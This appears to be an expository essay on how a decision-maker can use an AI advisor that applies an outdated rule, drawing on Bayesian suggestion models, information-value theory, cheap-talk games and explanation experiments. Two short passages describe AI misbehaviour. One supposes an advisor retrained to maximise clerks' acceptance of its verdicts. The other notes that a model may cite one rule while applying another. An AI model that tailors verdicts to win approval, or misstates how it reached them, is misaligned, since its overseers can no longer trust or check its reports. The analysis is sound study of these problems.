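The clerk may be wrong about how the verdict depends on the facts. If the advisor misreads an income of 30,000 as 3,000, it will grant the benefit, and she will sign a grant that is wrong under both rules. If misreadings reverse 5 percent of the verdicts at random, the advisor issues 59 grants on average, of which about 1.5, or 2.5 percent, are wrong under the new limit. Small misreadings do less damage, because after the limit rises, a grant is wrong only if the advisor reads an income above 24,000 as 20,000 or less, and an error of a few hundred can't do that. Refusals have a similar margin after the limit falls.

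The clerk can be wrong about the advisor's exact limit and still benefit from its advice. After the limit rises to 24,000, she can rely on the advisor's grants as long as it applies a limit of 24,000 or lower, whether that is 20,000, 18,000 or one that switches at random between the old and new limits. But she does need to know that the advisor applies only a limit of this kind. A language model that has picked up parts of several rules may not, in which case she can't safely rely on any of its verdicts.

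She could open some of the grants to find out, but a small sample proves little. If she checked 20 and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be almost 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. To lower that limit to 2 percent, she would need to check about 150 grants without finding a mistake, more than the advisor issues in two days. If she knows the old rule and has good reason to think the advisor follows it, she gets stronger assurance without opening any grants.

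A more serious difficulty arises when the current rule doesn't use the facts that the verdict narrows down. If the benefit now depends on years of residence, a refusal under the old rule still shows that the income is above 20,000, but the clerk can't use that information. Many new rules fall between these extremes. If households now qualify when rent takes more than a third of their income, people with low incomes will probably qualify more often, so the old verdict makes it more or less likely that a household qualifies but doesn't settle any case.

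### Treating advice as an observation

*Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2022) gives a way to calculate how a suggestion should change the odds. It treats a suggested action as an observation of the world, like a sensor reading. In its example, a pilot knows of another aircraft to the left when an air traffic controller suggests turning left. She can consider what would make a left turn sensible, such as high ground ahead, and revise her picture of the situation instead of simply obeying or ignoring the suggestion.

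In their model, an agent acts step by step without seeing the full state of the world, $s$. It keeps a probability for each possible state. At time $t$ it has taken an action $a_{t-1}$, made its own observation $o_t$ and received a suggestion $v_t$. It then updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule:

$$p(s_t \mid \text{all evidence}) \propto p(v_t \mid s_t)\; p(o_t \mid s_t, a_{t-1}) \sum_{s_{t-1}} p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\, p(s_{t-1} \mid \text{earlier evidence}).$$

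The sum is what the agent expected before the new evidence arrived. The middle factor is how likely its own observation is in each state, and the first factor is how likely the suggestion is. Without that first factor, this is the standard update for such problems. For a single file that the clerk hasn't opened, the formula reduces to

$$p(x \mid v) \propto p(v \mid x)\, p(x),$$

where $x$ stands for the facts of the application and $v$ for the verdict.

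The agent needs some model of how the suggester behaves to fill in $p(v \mid s)$. Asmar and Kochenderfer offer two, both built from the agent's own way of deciding. In the *scaled rational* model, the suggester recommends what the agent's own policy $\pi$ would choose in the true state with probability $\tau$, and otherwise picks at random among the other actions in the set $A$:

$$p(v \mid s) = \begin{cases} \tau & \text{if } v = \pi(s) \\ \dfrac{1-\tau}{|A|-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

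In the *noisy rational* model, the suggester is more likely to recommend an action the more the agent stands to gain from it. If $Q(s,v)$ is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action $v$ in state $s$, then

$$p(v \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\lambda\, Q(s,v))}{\sum_{a} \exp(\lambda\, Q(s,a))}.$$

$\lambda$ measures how good the suggester is. If three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3, a suggester with $\lambda = 0$ picks each one a third of the time. At $\lambda = 1$ it picks the best one 67 percent of the time, and at $\lambda = 5$ it almost always does.

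### Simulations with good and bad suggesters

Asmar and Kochenderfer tested both models in simulations, with software as both agent and suggester. In one game, RockSample, a robot crosses a grid of rocks and earns 10 points for sampling a good rock but loses 10 for a bad one. It knows where the rocks are but not which are good. With four rocks and no advice, the robot averaged 10.1 points. When it obeyed every suggestion from an all-knowing suggester, it averaged 16.9, and 8.4 suggestions per game differed from its own plan. When it instead used the scaled rational update with $\tau = 0.99$, it averaged 16.4, and only 2.8 suggestions per game differed from its plan. A single suggestion could change its beliefs about the rocks and so improve several later moves.

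The update also worked with poor suggesters. Even when more than half of the suggestions were random, the robot did better than it did alone. In another test, the suggester was only partly informed, starting with a 75 percent belief that each good rock was good and a 25 percent belief that each bad rock was good. The robot scored 13.7 points by obeying it and 14.6 by updating. But when the suggester recognised every good rock and was unsure only about the bad ones, obeying did slightly better, scoring 16.0 points against 15.2. A suggester that started with no more information than the robot did not help either way.

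A later paper, *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025), shows more clearly that following advice is different from learning from it. Without advice, a robot scored 10.2 on the four-rock game. When it obeyed every suggestion from a suggester at $\lambda = 1$, it scored 3.2. When it used the same suggestions to update its beliefs, with the right value of $\lambda$, it scored 13.1.

Misinterpreting the advice can also do harm. In a version with eight rocks, a robot that assumed $\lambda = 5$ when the true value was 1 scored 15.0, compared with 21.6 without advice and 23.6 with the correct assumption. To prevent this, Asmar and Kochenderfer let the robot learn the suggester's quality as it goes, by keeping a probability for each of five values of $\lambda$. This robot also scored 23.6, without being told the true value.

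The suggesters in these tests were noisy or ill-informed, and none applied an old rule accurately. The closest was a simple sensor in a chasing game called Tag, which gave a direction only when the target was near certain walls. Its suggestions came from a fixed rule that differed from the agent's policy, yet the agent's score improved from about −10.8 without advice to −7.35 with it. This is encouraging for an outdated advisor, but the sensor's rule still pointed towards the target, whereas an outdated rule points away from the correct decision in all cases where that decision has changed.

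### Putting the old rule into the calculation

Both models assume that the suggester wants what the agent wants and would decide roughly as the agent would. An outdated advisor breaks this assumption. If the clerk bases $p(v \mid x)$ on what she would have recommended, she uses the current limit and concludes that everyone who was refused earns more than 24,000. She then accepts all ten wrongful refusals, even though she applies Bayes' rule correctly.

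Allowing for errors is not enough either. Suppose she knows that the advisor is right 90 percent of the time and treats its mistakes as random. This is the scaled rational model with $\tau = 0.9$. Before seeing a verdict, she knows that 70 percent of applicants qualify under the new limit. The table compares what she would conclude under three assumptions.

| The clerk assumes that the advisor applies | Share of grants she expects to be wrong | Share of refusals she expects to be wrong |
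|---|---|---|
| the current rule, without errors | 0% | 0% |
| the current rule, with 10% random errors | 4.5% | 20.6% |
| the old rule, without errors | 0% | 25% |

Only the last row is correct. The random-error assumption comes fairly close on refusals but leads her to doubt the grants, all of which are right. If the office requires every decision to be correct, that doubt would make her open all 100 files instead of 40.

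The correct version puts the old rule, $r_s$, into the likelihood:

$$p(v \mid x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v = r_s(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

She uses the old rule only to interpret the advice, and then uses the current rule, $r_t$, only to work out what the remaining possibilities mean for her decision. If the advisor sometimes misreads a file, she can replace the 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05.

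Learning the advisor's reliability over time wouldn't correct a wrong choice of rule. Every candidate in the 2025 experiments is a better or worse judge of the same goal, so a robot with an outdated advisor can only rate that advisor as mediocre. Asmar and Kochenderfer note that their method works with any model of the suggester, so the candidates could include an advisor that applies last year's rule. They also suggest linking changes in reliability to identifiable events. The date a new limit takes effect is such an event, and the clerk knows it in advance.

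### What a verdict is worth

Amin and colleagues, whose model splits the benefit of an advisor into useful information and misuse, define the value of a piece of information by how much it could reduce the expected loss. For a signal $S$,

$$v(S) = L_0 - L(S),$$

where $L_0$ is the smallest expected loss without any signal and $L(S)$ is the smallest expected loss for someone who makes the best possible use of $S$. The value can't be negative, because one can always ignore a signal.

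Suppose the clerk has no time to open any files and loses one point for each wrong decision. After the limit rises to 24,000, 70 of the 100 applicants qualify. Without the advisor, her best policy is to grant every application, and she makes 30 errors. With the verdicts, her best policy is to accept them all, and she makes ten, so the verdicts are worth 20 points. If the limit instead falls to 16,000, again changing ten cases, only 50 applicants qualify. She would then make 50 errors without the verdicts and ten with them, so they are worth 40 points.

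By this measure, the verdicts are worth twice as much after the tightening. But if the office requires all 100 decisions to be correct, the verdicts are worth more after the loosening, because they let her skip 60 files instead of 40. Their value depends on the decision she has to make and on what she could do without them.

A signal can even be informative and have no value for a particular decision. Suppose that after the switch to a rent test, 39 of the 60 applicants with low incomes qualify, and 22 of the 40 with higher incomes. A clerk who can't open any files should grant all 100 applications, with or without the old verdicts, because most people in both groups qualify. If she has time to open 40 files, however, she should open those of the 40 applicants the old rule refused, because 18 of them don't qualify, compared with an average of 15.6 in 40 files chosen at random.

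Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, calls one signal *more informative* than another if a person who has it can do at least as well in every decision problem, a definition he took from earlier work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. He showed that this holds whenever the second signal can be produced from the first, possibly with some randomness, without any further information about the truth. For example, a person with an original document could make a blurred photocopy of it, so they can always do at least as well as someone who has only the copy.

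He also proved the converse when there are only two possible states of the world: if one signal is at least as good as another for every decision, then a person can produce the other from it. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof of a more general version by Sherman and Stein and extended it to signals with infinitely many outcomes. For many pairs of signals, neither is better for every decision.

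Anyone who knows an applicant's income can work out the verdict under any income limit, so the income is at least as informative as the verdict and stays useful if the limit moves again. But a verdict based on the old limit of 20,000 and one based on the new limit of 24,000 can't be ranked as information about incomes. The new verdict is perfect for the current benefit, while the old one is better for a second benefit, say free school meals, that still uses the old limit. Updating the advisor would therefore remove information that the office might want for another purpose, unless the update also kept the income figure.

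### Information that only one of them has

The value of a verdict on its own matters less to the clerk than what it adds to her own knowledge. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, developed a way to measure this from records of people's decisions. They reason that any information a person uses must show up in her decisions. If $R(\cdot)$ is the best expected payoff from a set of signals, the value that a new signal $V$ adds to a person's decisions $D$ is

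$$R(D \cup V) - R(D).$$

If the result is close to zero, either the signal is irrelevant or the person's decisions already reflect it, for example because the clerk has read the whole file.

Guo and colleagues tested the measure by asking 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Participants saw six features of each house, but two had meaningless labels and altered scales, so only a model could make good use of them. One AI used all six features, with some noise added, and the other used only the four that people could interpret. The two AIs were almost equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3 and 14.5 percent, but by the measure above, the six-feature AI offered considerably more new information. Participants' percentage errors fell by 6.24 points with that AI and by 5.96 points with the other. The difference is in the predicted direction but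 small, so having new information available didn't mean that people made much use of it.

Their analysis of an earlier experiment on deepfake videos shows a larger shortfall. The AI's predictions contained about 65 percent of the information value available for the task, and people's own judgements about 15 percent. When people decided with the AI's help, their decisions contained about 30 percent, which was more than they achieved alone but less than half of what the AI's predictions offered.

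An analyst using the framework estimates the link between signals and correct decisions from past cases, so it needs care after a rule change. In last year's records, every refusal by the advisor was correct. An analyst who relied on those records would conclude that the verdicts are perfect and that the clerk adds nothing, because the clerk contributes knowledge of the new rule, which is absent from every old case. The analyst would first have to recalculate which decisions in the old files are correct under the current rule.

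### Counting the same evidence twice

So far the clerk has made the best use of what she knows. More information never hurts someone who does that, but it can hurt someone who mistakes agreement for independent confirmation, as people do in the model by Amin and colleagues.

Their medical example shows how much independence matters. One person in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of cases and each raise a false alarm for 1 percent of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is only 6.5 percent. If both do, on independent evidence, it is 83.1 percent. But if both flags come from the same shadow on the same scan, and the doctor and the AI always react to it in the same way, the second flag adds nothing. The chance is still 6.5 percent, and a doctor who treats the agreement as confirmation will be far too confident.

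To find out when such a mistake outweighs the benefit of the advice, Amin and colleagues consider a person who estimates a number. *Precision* means one divided by the variance of the error, so better information has higher precision. Write $\tau_0$ for the precision of what everyone knows at the start, $\tau_H$ for that of the person's own information, $\tau_A$ for the AI's, and $\rho$ for the share of the AI's information that the person already has. If she ignores the overlap, her expected squared error is

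$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{2\rho\,\tau_A}{T^2}, \qquad T = \tau_0 + \tau_H + \tau_A.$$

The first term is the error she would have if the two sources really were independent. The second is the penalty for the overlap. When less than half of the AI's information is old to her, the advice always helps on balance. When more than half is, it helps only if

$$\tau_A > (\tau_0 + \tau_H)(2\rho - 1).$$

If $\tau_0$ and $\tau_H$ are both 1 and the overlap is 70 percent, the AI's precision must exceed 0.8 for its verdict to help the person. If the precision is lower, she would do better not to look at the verdict.

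The same mistake can enter the calculation for suggestions. Asmar and Kochenderfer multiply the likelihood of the agent's own observation by that of the suggestion, which is correct only if the two are independent given the true state. If the clerk and the advisor have both read the same summary page with a mistyped income, their agreement doesn't make the income any more likely to be right.

A person and an outdated advisor may also have learned the rule from the same source. Suppose the clerk isn't sure whether the new limit applies to students, but vaguely remembers from last year's office guide that it doesn't. The advisor then refuses a student with an income of 22,000. This fits her memory, but it isn't evidence about students, because the advisor would have refused anyone with that income. She should look up the notice.

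### A known bias and a strategic advisor

The clerk can work back from a verdict to the facts because the advisor's rule doesn't depend on how she uses its advice. For the same reason, she can correct an advisor's income estimates if she knows they are always 4,000 too low. Human advisors often have a known bias too, for example towards higher spending, and it might seem possible to correct for it in the same way.

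In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel showed why this fails when the advisor chooses its messages to influence the decision. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture gives a simple version. An advisor knows a number $t$ between 0 and 1, such as the ideal level of spending, and sends a message to a decision maker, who knows only that all values are equally likely. The decision maker wants to choose $y = t$, while the advisor wants $y = t + \beta$. Both know the bias $\beta$.

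If the decision maker took every message at face value, the advisor would report $t + \beta$ instead of $t$. If she subtracted $\beta$ from each report, he would report $t + 2\beta$, and so on. Exact reports can't survive this, but vague ones can. Suppose the advisor says only whether $t$ is "low" or "high", with the dividing line at $t_1$. The decision maker responds with the middle of the range, $t_1/2$ or $(1+t_1)/2$. For the code to hold, an advisor who sees exactly $t_1$ must be indifferent between the two responses, so his preferred decision, $t_1 + \beta$, must lie halfway between them. This gives

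$$t_1 = \tfrac{1}{2} - 2\beta.$$

With a bias of 0.1, the line between "low" and "high" is at 0.3. The decision maker chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". No code with three or more ranges would hold at this bias, and if the bias is 0.25 or more, even the two-range code doesn't hold.

Sobel and Crawford proved that communication always takes this form under their assumptions. The advisor reveals only which range the truth lies in, and, under further conditions, the best available code becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences move closer together. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in one proof and repaired it. The theorem stands.)

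The outdated advisor's verdict also reveals only a range of incomes, either up to 20,000 or above it, but for a different reason. The answer has to be yes or no. If the clerk asks for the income itself, she gets it, and that solves the problem of a moved limit. Asking a strategic advisor for a more precise answer doesn't help, because he would use the extra precision to exaggerate.

Advisors who lose something by exaggerating fall between these two cases. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008), such an advisor inflates almost every report, and the decision maker expects this and corrects for it. Her correction recovers the truth for low values. At the top of the scale the advisor has no room left to inflate, so different high values produce the same report and she can't tell them apart. As the advisor loses more by lying, it comes close to telling the truth.

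A strategic advisor can also react to what the decision maker knows. Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, found that giving the decision maker some information of her own may make the advisor's messages less informative. But under a fixed old rule, a refusal means an income above 20,000 no matter how much the clerk knows about the new limit.

An AI advisor could lose this useful rigidity if its developer retrained it to maximise how often clerks accept its verdicts. It might then recommend approval for applications that clerks tend to grant, regardless of income. A refusal would depend partly on the clerks' habits, so a clerk could no longer infer the facts of the file from it.

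## When explanations save time, and when they cost it

After the limit rises, the clerk still has to spend 12 minutes on each of the 40 files that the advisor refuses. If the advisor had put the income next to its verdict, she could have compared it with the new limit instead.

An *explanation* here means anything the advisor shows besides the verdict, such as the facts it read, the rule it applied or an argument for its decision. Some explanations save the clerk most of the 12 minutes, while others take time to read without reducing her work.

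### What survives a change of rule

To reach a verdict, the advisor finds the payslips, reads the amounts, adds them up to get a yearly income, and compares the total with the limit. A rule change alters one of these steps. The advisor's results before that step are as reliable as they were last year, but those from that step onward may be wrong. It is therefore most useful to show the clerk the last result before the changed step.

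When only the limit has changed, that result is the yearly income. But suppose the limit stays at 20,000 and overtime no longer counts as income. A man has earned 22,000, including 2,500 for overtime. The clerk needs the separate entries from his payslips, not just the total, to subtract the overtime, get 19,500 and grant the benefit. Separate entries remain useful after more kinds of rule change than a total does. They also give the clerk more work, so an office where only the limit ever changes would be better off with the total.

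The table compares four things the advisor could show for a refused applicant who earns 22,000. The minutes are assumptions, like the other numbers in the example.

| What the advisor shows | What the clerk can still use at a limit of 24,000 | Her minutes on the file |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only: refuse | The income is above 20,000 | 12 |
| Verdict and rule: refuse, income over the limit of 20,000 | The income is above 20,000 | 12 |
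| Verdict, fact and location: refuse, yearly income 22,000, final payslip, page 4 | The income is 22,000 | 3 |
| Persuasive rationale: refuse, the household is comfortably placed and shows no sign of hardship | The income is above 20,000 | 14 |

A clerk who already knows that the advisor applies the old limit learns nothing when it states the rule. The statement would help her if she were unsure, for instance because the advisor is a language model that has picked up parts of several rules, but a model can cite one limit and apply another. If the advisor instead gives the income it extracted, she can check that figure on page 4, however the advisor reached its verdict.

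The page number matters almost as much as the income figure. Without the page number, she must trust the figure or search the file for it, and searching takes up a large part of the 12 minutes.

The persuasive rationale takes two minutes to read and contains no number she could compare with 24,000, so she still works through the file as usual. (It may also make her more willing to accept a wrong refusal, which is a separate problem.) If the same paragraph mentioned the income and the page, it would be as useful as the bare fact but slower to read.

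### The time condition

Write $s$ for the time it takes to solve a case from scratch, $r$ for the time it takes to read the explanation and $c$ for the time it takes to check it. In a share $q$ of cases the check turns up a fault, and repairing it takes a further time $f$. The explanation saves time on average if

$$r + c + q f < s.$$

For the clerk, $s$ is 12 minutes. She needs one minute to compare the extracted income with the current limit and two more to confirm the figure on page 4. If the figure is wrong, she works through the whole file, so $f$ is also 12. Her average is $3 + 12q$ minutes, which stays below 12 as long as fewer than 75 percent of the figures are wrong. If 5 percent are wrong, her average is 3.6 minutes.

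The time the clerk saves depends on how reliably the advisor reads incomes, not on whether its verdicts are right. She compares the income with 24,000 on every file she reads, and the comparison takes no longer when it reverses the verdict than when it confirms it. An advisor that read incomes correctly but was wrong in every refusal would save her as much time on refusals as this one does.

Explanations save less time when the new rule depends on a fact that the advisor never looked for. Suppose the limit rises to 24,000 and applicants must also have savings below 10,000. She can't rely on either verdict, so she has to check all 100 files. Looking up the savings by hand takes, say, six minutes. The 30 applicants with incomes above 24,000 fail on income alone and need three minutes each, while the other 70 need nine. Her average is 7.2 minutes, still well below 12. If years of residence replace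 income, the extracted income is no help, and a clerk who checks it first spends 15 minutes on a file instead of 12.

All these figures compare a quick check with a more thorough one. The clerk turns to page 4 and confirms that the payslip shows 22,000, but she doesn't find out whether page 9 contains a payslip from another job. Someone who works through the whole file would probably notice it. The three-minute check therefore gives a somewhat weaker guarantee than the 12-minute review it replaces, and an office that needs the full guarantee can't count all nine minutes as saved.

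### Verifying an answer instead of finding it

*Verification* means checking a proposed answer, which for many problems is much easier than working one out. A sudoku takes perhaps half an hour to solve, but a completed one takes a minute to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) bases a theory of explanations on this difference. The paper argues that when an AI recommends and a person decides, an explanation improves the result only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation.

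The idea that an answer can be easier to check than to find comes from computer science. One example is the problem of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding such a colouring, if one exists, can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network, but checking one only requires looking at each connection once. Similarly, anyone can check a path drawn through a maze by following it to see whether it crosses a wall.

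Most explanations that researchers have tested are different, and typically show how much each feature of a case counted towards the AI's answer, for example by highlighting words in a film review. A reader can see that the word "wowed" counted as praise and still not know whether the review as a whole is favourable. But highlighting can still be useful. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia settles it.

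Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier experiments to support the theory. They judged that the explanation did not allow verification in 24 of them. In 21 of those 24, the person and the AI together did not beat the better of the two working alone. In the other three they did, but they did as well when the person saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In the remaining five results, the explanation did allow verification, and all five teams beat both the person and the AI. This clean split is less impressive than it looks, because Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves when the results were already public, and "allows verification" leaves some room for judgement.

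Verification can make even a very poor advisor useful. In one of the paper's examples, Avery sorts images into 1,000 categories and gets 80 percent right, while the AI gets 10 percent right. If Avery can always tell when the AI is right, she can take those answers and solve the rest herself, so the team gets $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 82$ percent right. But the example leaves out her time. With the clerk's numbers, Avery would spend three minutes checking each answer and another 12 solving each of the 90 percent that fail, for an average of 13.8 minutes per image instead of 12. So an explanation that allows perfect verification can improve accuracy and still make the work take longer, if the AI is wrong often enough.

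Some questions also require checking more than one answer. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where a person must say which is nearest. They expect that showing the path to the recommended exit would help little, because the person would still have to find the other two paths, but that showing all three would help. A clerk would have the same problem if her office could pay only the 60 poorest applicants. She could verify one applicant's income in three minutes and still not know whether that applicant is among the 60.

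### When the rule in the explanation is the mistake

An outdated advisor is an unusual test of the theory, because every explanation that includes the limit contains a false statement. Suppose the advisor explains a refusal by citing an income of 26,000 on page 4 and a limit of 20,000. The limit is now 24,000, so the reason is wrong, but the refusal is right because the income is still above the limit.

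Fok and Weld discuss such cases under the heading "right for the wrong reason". In their view, a person who spots the faulty reason may wrongly reject the answer, and even if she avoids that mistake, she still has to solve the problem from scratch and saves no time. This is plausible for a lung scan on which the AI has highlighted something outside the lung, but it isn't true of the clerk, who crosses out 20,000, writes 24,000, sees that 26,000 is still too high and finishes in three minutes. After the limit rises, 30 of the advisor's 40 refusals are right for the wrong reason, so if she had to start over each time, she would lose most of what the explanations save her.

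The central claim holds, because the extracted income does let the clerk verify the verdict. But an explanation should not be treated as wholly sound or wholly unsound. Here, the clerk can discard the outdated rule and keep the income. She couldn't do that if the outdated rule came earlier in the calculation. If an advisor used last year's formula to adjust incomes for family size and showed only the adjusted figure, she could neither use that figure nor correct it.

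She also has to check the advisor's argument against the current limit, because an argument based on the old limit can be sound in every other respect. Fok and Weld note that verification requires enough knowledge of the task to recognise a correct solution. Here, the only knowledge she needs is the current limit, which the advisor doesn't have.

Their theory also covers the clerk's strategy of signing every grant unread and examining only the refusals. In their view, explanations seldom improve on such a strategy unless they help someone check the advice. Explanations of the 60 grants would therefore be wasted on the clerk. All the benefit would come from the 40 refusals, where explanations would cut her time from eight hours to two.

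### Mazes and the cost of checking

In the clerk's example, she checks the income because the arithmetic shows that checking is worthwhile. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments, with 731 participants, on whether real people behave this way. The mazes in these experiments closely resemble the clerk's situation because the AI broke a rule that every participant knew, that a path can't go through a wall, and the explanation showed where.

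Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was real. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants saw only its answer, and others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. The mazes came in three sizes, from 10 by 10 squares to 50 by 50.

Highlighting made no detectable difference to overreliance in the small mazes, which people could solve almost at a glance. In the largest mazes, it clearly reduced the share of wrong answers that people accepted. The estimate for the medium mazes pointed the same way but was too uncertain to support a conclusion. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results by proposing that people weigh the effort of solving the maze, checking the path or simply accepting the answer. If checking takes about as much effort as solving, the explanation changes nothing,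 and people who want to avoid effort accept the answer. Checking becomes more attractive when solving is much harder.

They then made checking harder by replacing the highlighted path with the same path in words, a long list of steps such as left, up and right. Overreliance was higher than with the highlighted path and no different from overreliance with the bare answer. The list contained everything needed to catch the error, but few people were willing to trace it square by square. People would probably also fail to use the income if an advisor buried it in its fourth paragraph.

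Making errors more visible helped further. In one version, the path turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version ever accepted a wrong answer. This is encouraging but hard to copy, because a program that can colour the illegal part of a path has already detected the error and could withhold the answer instead. Similarly, software that could highlight every income between 20,000 and 24,000 would have to contain the new limit, which the office could then use to correct the verdicts.

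Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned a bonus of 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last experiment, the full reward for a maze was 100 credits, and participants could give up some of it to see an explanation. They gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one. So people seem to have a fair sense of which explanations save them effort, at least in a task where they can see the effort involved.

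These experiments measured how often people accepted wrong answers, so they show only indirectly how much time an explanation saves. The explanations were also perfect records of what the simulated AI had done. In the clerk's office the difference in time is large, three minutes versus 12, which by this account should make her check. But she has to remember the current limit, because it isn't printed on the file the way walls are printed on a maze.

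### What people learn from a rationale

An explanation that takes more time to read than it saves might still be worth reading if the person learns from it and works faster later. In *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, Das and Chernova (2020) tested whether people learn from explanations in chess, with 60 players who knew the rules but weren't experts. On each of three consecutive days, participants played three games without help, three with whatever help their group received, and three more without help. Every game was an endgame that the participant, playing White, could win in fewer than five moves against a computer that always played its best move.

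One group got no help. A second group saw the best move highlighted, which amounts to a verdict. The other two groups also saw a written reason for the move. One group's reasons came only from the factors that the chess program Stockfish uses to evaluate a position, such as how freely the pieces can move. The other group also got reasons that a human expert would give, for example that the move captures a piece or leads to checkmate.

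In Das and Chernova's unaided games, players who had seen only the best move did no better on the study's measures than those who had practised alone. Neither did players given reasons based on Stockfish's factors. Players whose reasons also included an expert's additions won significantly more often than both the group that had practised alone and the group that had seen only the move, but their moves were significantly better only than those of the group that had practised alone. They did not significantly outperform the group given the narrower reasons, so the experiment can't show that the expert's additions made the difference. If the additions did help, it may be partly because they were easier to check. A player can see on the board that a move captures a piece, but "mobility" is harder to verify.

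The advisor in this study was better than the players and always right by the rules of the game, which don't change. Someone who learns from an outdated advisor can pick up outdated rules along with useful skills. A new clerk who learned the job from the advisor's reasons would know where to find the yearly total on a payslip, which would keep saving time, but she would also learn the outdated limit of 20,000.

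### Showing facts or recommending actions

If a rule change leaves the advisor's facts correct but may make its verdict wrong, the advisor could show only the facts and leave the decision to the clerk. Researchers in aviation and military command studied this choice long before language models existed. In 1990, Crocoll and Coury compared status information with recommendations in a task where people identified aircraft. Hora de Carvalho (2024) reports in *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* that when the aid was imperfect, people did better with information about the aircraft's status alone than with recommendations. A later flight-simulator study confirmed the pattern.

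In a study by Rovira and colleagues (2007), participants played a commander who had to pick the most dangerous enemy target on a map and choose a friendly unit to engage it. The decision aid came in four versions. One listed all possible pairings of enemy target and friendly unit, with the relevant distances, but made no recommendation. Another ranked the pairings, a third showed only the best three, and the last named a single best choice. The aid was right in either 60 or 80 percent of cases.

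According to Hora de Carvalho, when the aid was right, people decided faster than they did without it and about as accurately, but when it was wrong, their accuracy fell. At the higher reliability, errors did more harm when the aid made a recommendation than when it only listed information. At 60 percent reliability, both kinds of aid did harm. People reported a higher workload when they had only information, and they trusted the recommendations more.

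A meta-analysis published in 2014 combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. It used rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how consistently one ordering follows another. More automation was associated with better performance while the system worked (0.51) and worse performance after it broke down (−0.34). Both correlations were stronger, at 0.68 and −0.90, in the six experiments that compared a system that only analysed information with one that also chose or carried out actions. The −0.90 seems to come from only two of those six, so its size deserves little weight. The breakdowns were also complete, so people had to do the whole task by hand. An outdated advisor keeps working and looks the same, so its failures are harder to notice, but it can still read the facts as well as before.

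That last difference strengthens the case for showing facts. In the older experiments, an unreliable information display could show incorrect facts, which is presumably why it did harm at 60 percent. The clerk's advisor would show her the incomes, which are the part of its work that contains no errors.

Newer work with pilots supports the same conclusion and adds a reason less related to errors. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compares a system that recommends a decision with one that supports pilots continuously while they form their own. The pilots' comments suggested that designers should help people gather information quickly instead of giving them a finished recommendation. This evidence is what pilots said they wanted, which may differ from what makes them faster.

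Removing the verdicts would still be a mistake in the clerk's office, because they let her sign the 60 grants without reading them. If the advisor showed only incomes and page numbers, she would have to look at all 100 figures. That would take little time if she trusted them, but checking each one against the payslip would take 300 minutes instead of the 120 she needs for the refusals. The best display for her gives a plain verdict where the old rule still settles the case, and the income with its page number where it doesn't.

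### Experienced developers who worked more slowly with AI

The best-known evidence that the time condition can fail comes from software development. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial run at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, in large projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a coin flip decided whether they could use AI. Most of those who used it worked in Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

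The developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). Using it was optional, so they must generally have turned to it because they expected it to help. They had predicted that it would cut their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger savings.

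The time condition suggests how such a loss can happen. These developers knew their projects so well that they could solve a task from scratch comparatively quickly, which makes $s$ small. Checking was slow because the code had to meet high standards, including unwritten conventions that experienced contributors know. An AI that doesn't know them can produce code that runs but still needs repair. Like the clerk, the developers know rules that the AI doesn't. But the clerk can put her rule into one number and apply it in seconds, while a developer has to read the code line by line. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed to it.

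By contrast, in an earlier experiment by Peng and colleagues, developers with AI were 56 percent faster at writing a simple web server. Becker and colleagues object that such a task is unlike most real work and probably resembles much of the AI's training data. The task also came with automatic tests that the developers could see, so checking the code took almost no time. Both differences favour the AI, and comparing the two experiments can't show how much each one mattered.

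The 19 percent figure is now out of date. METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

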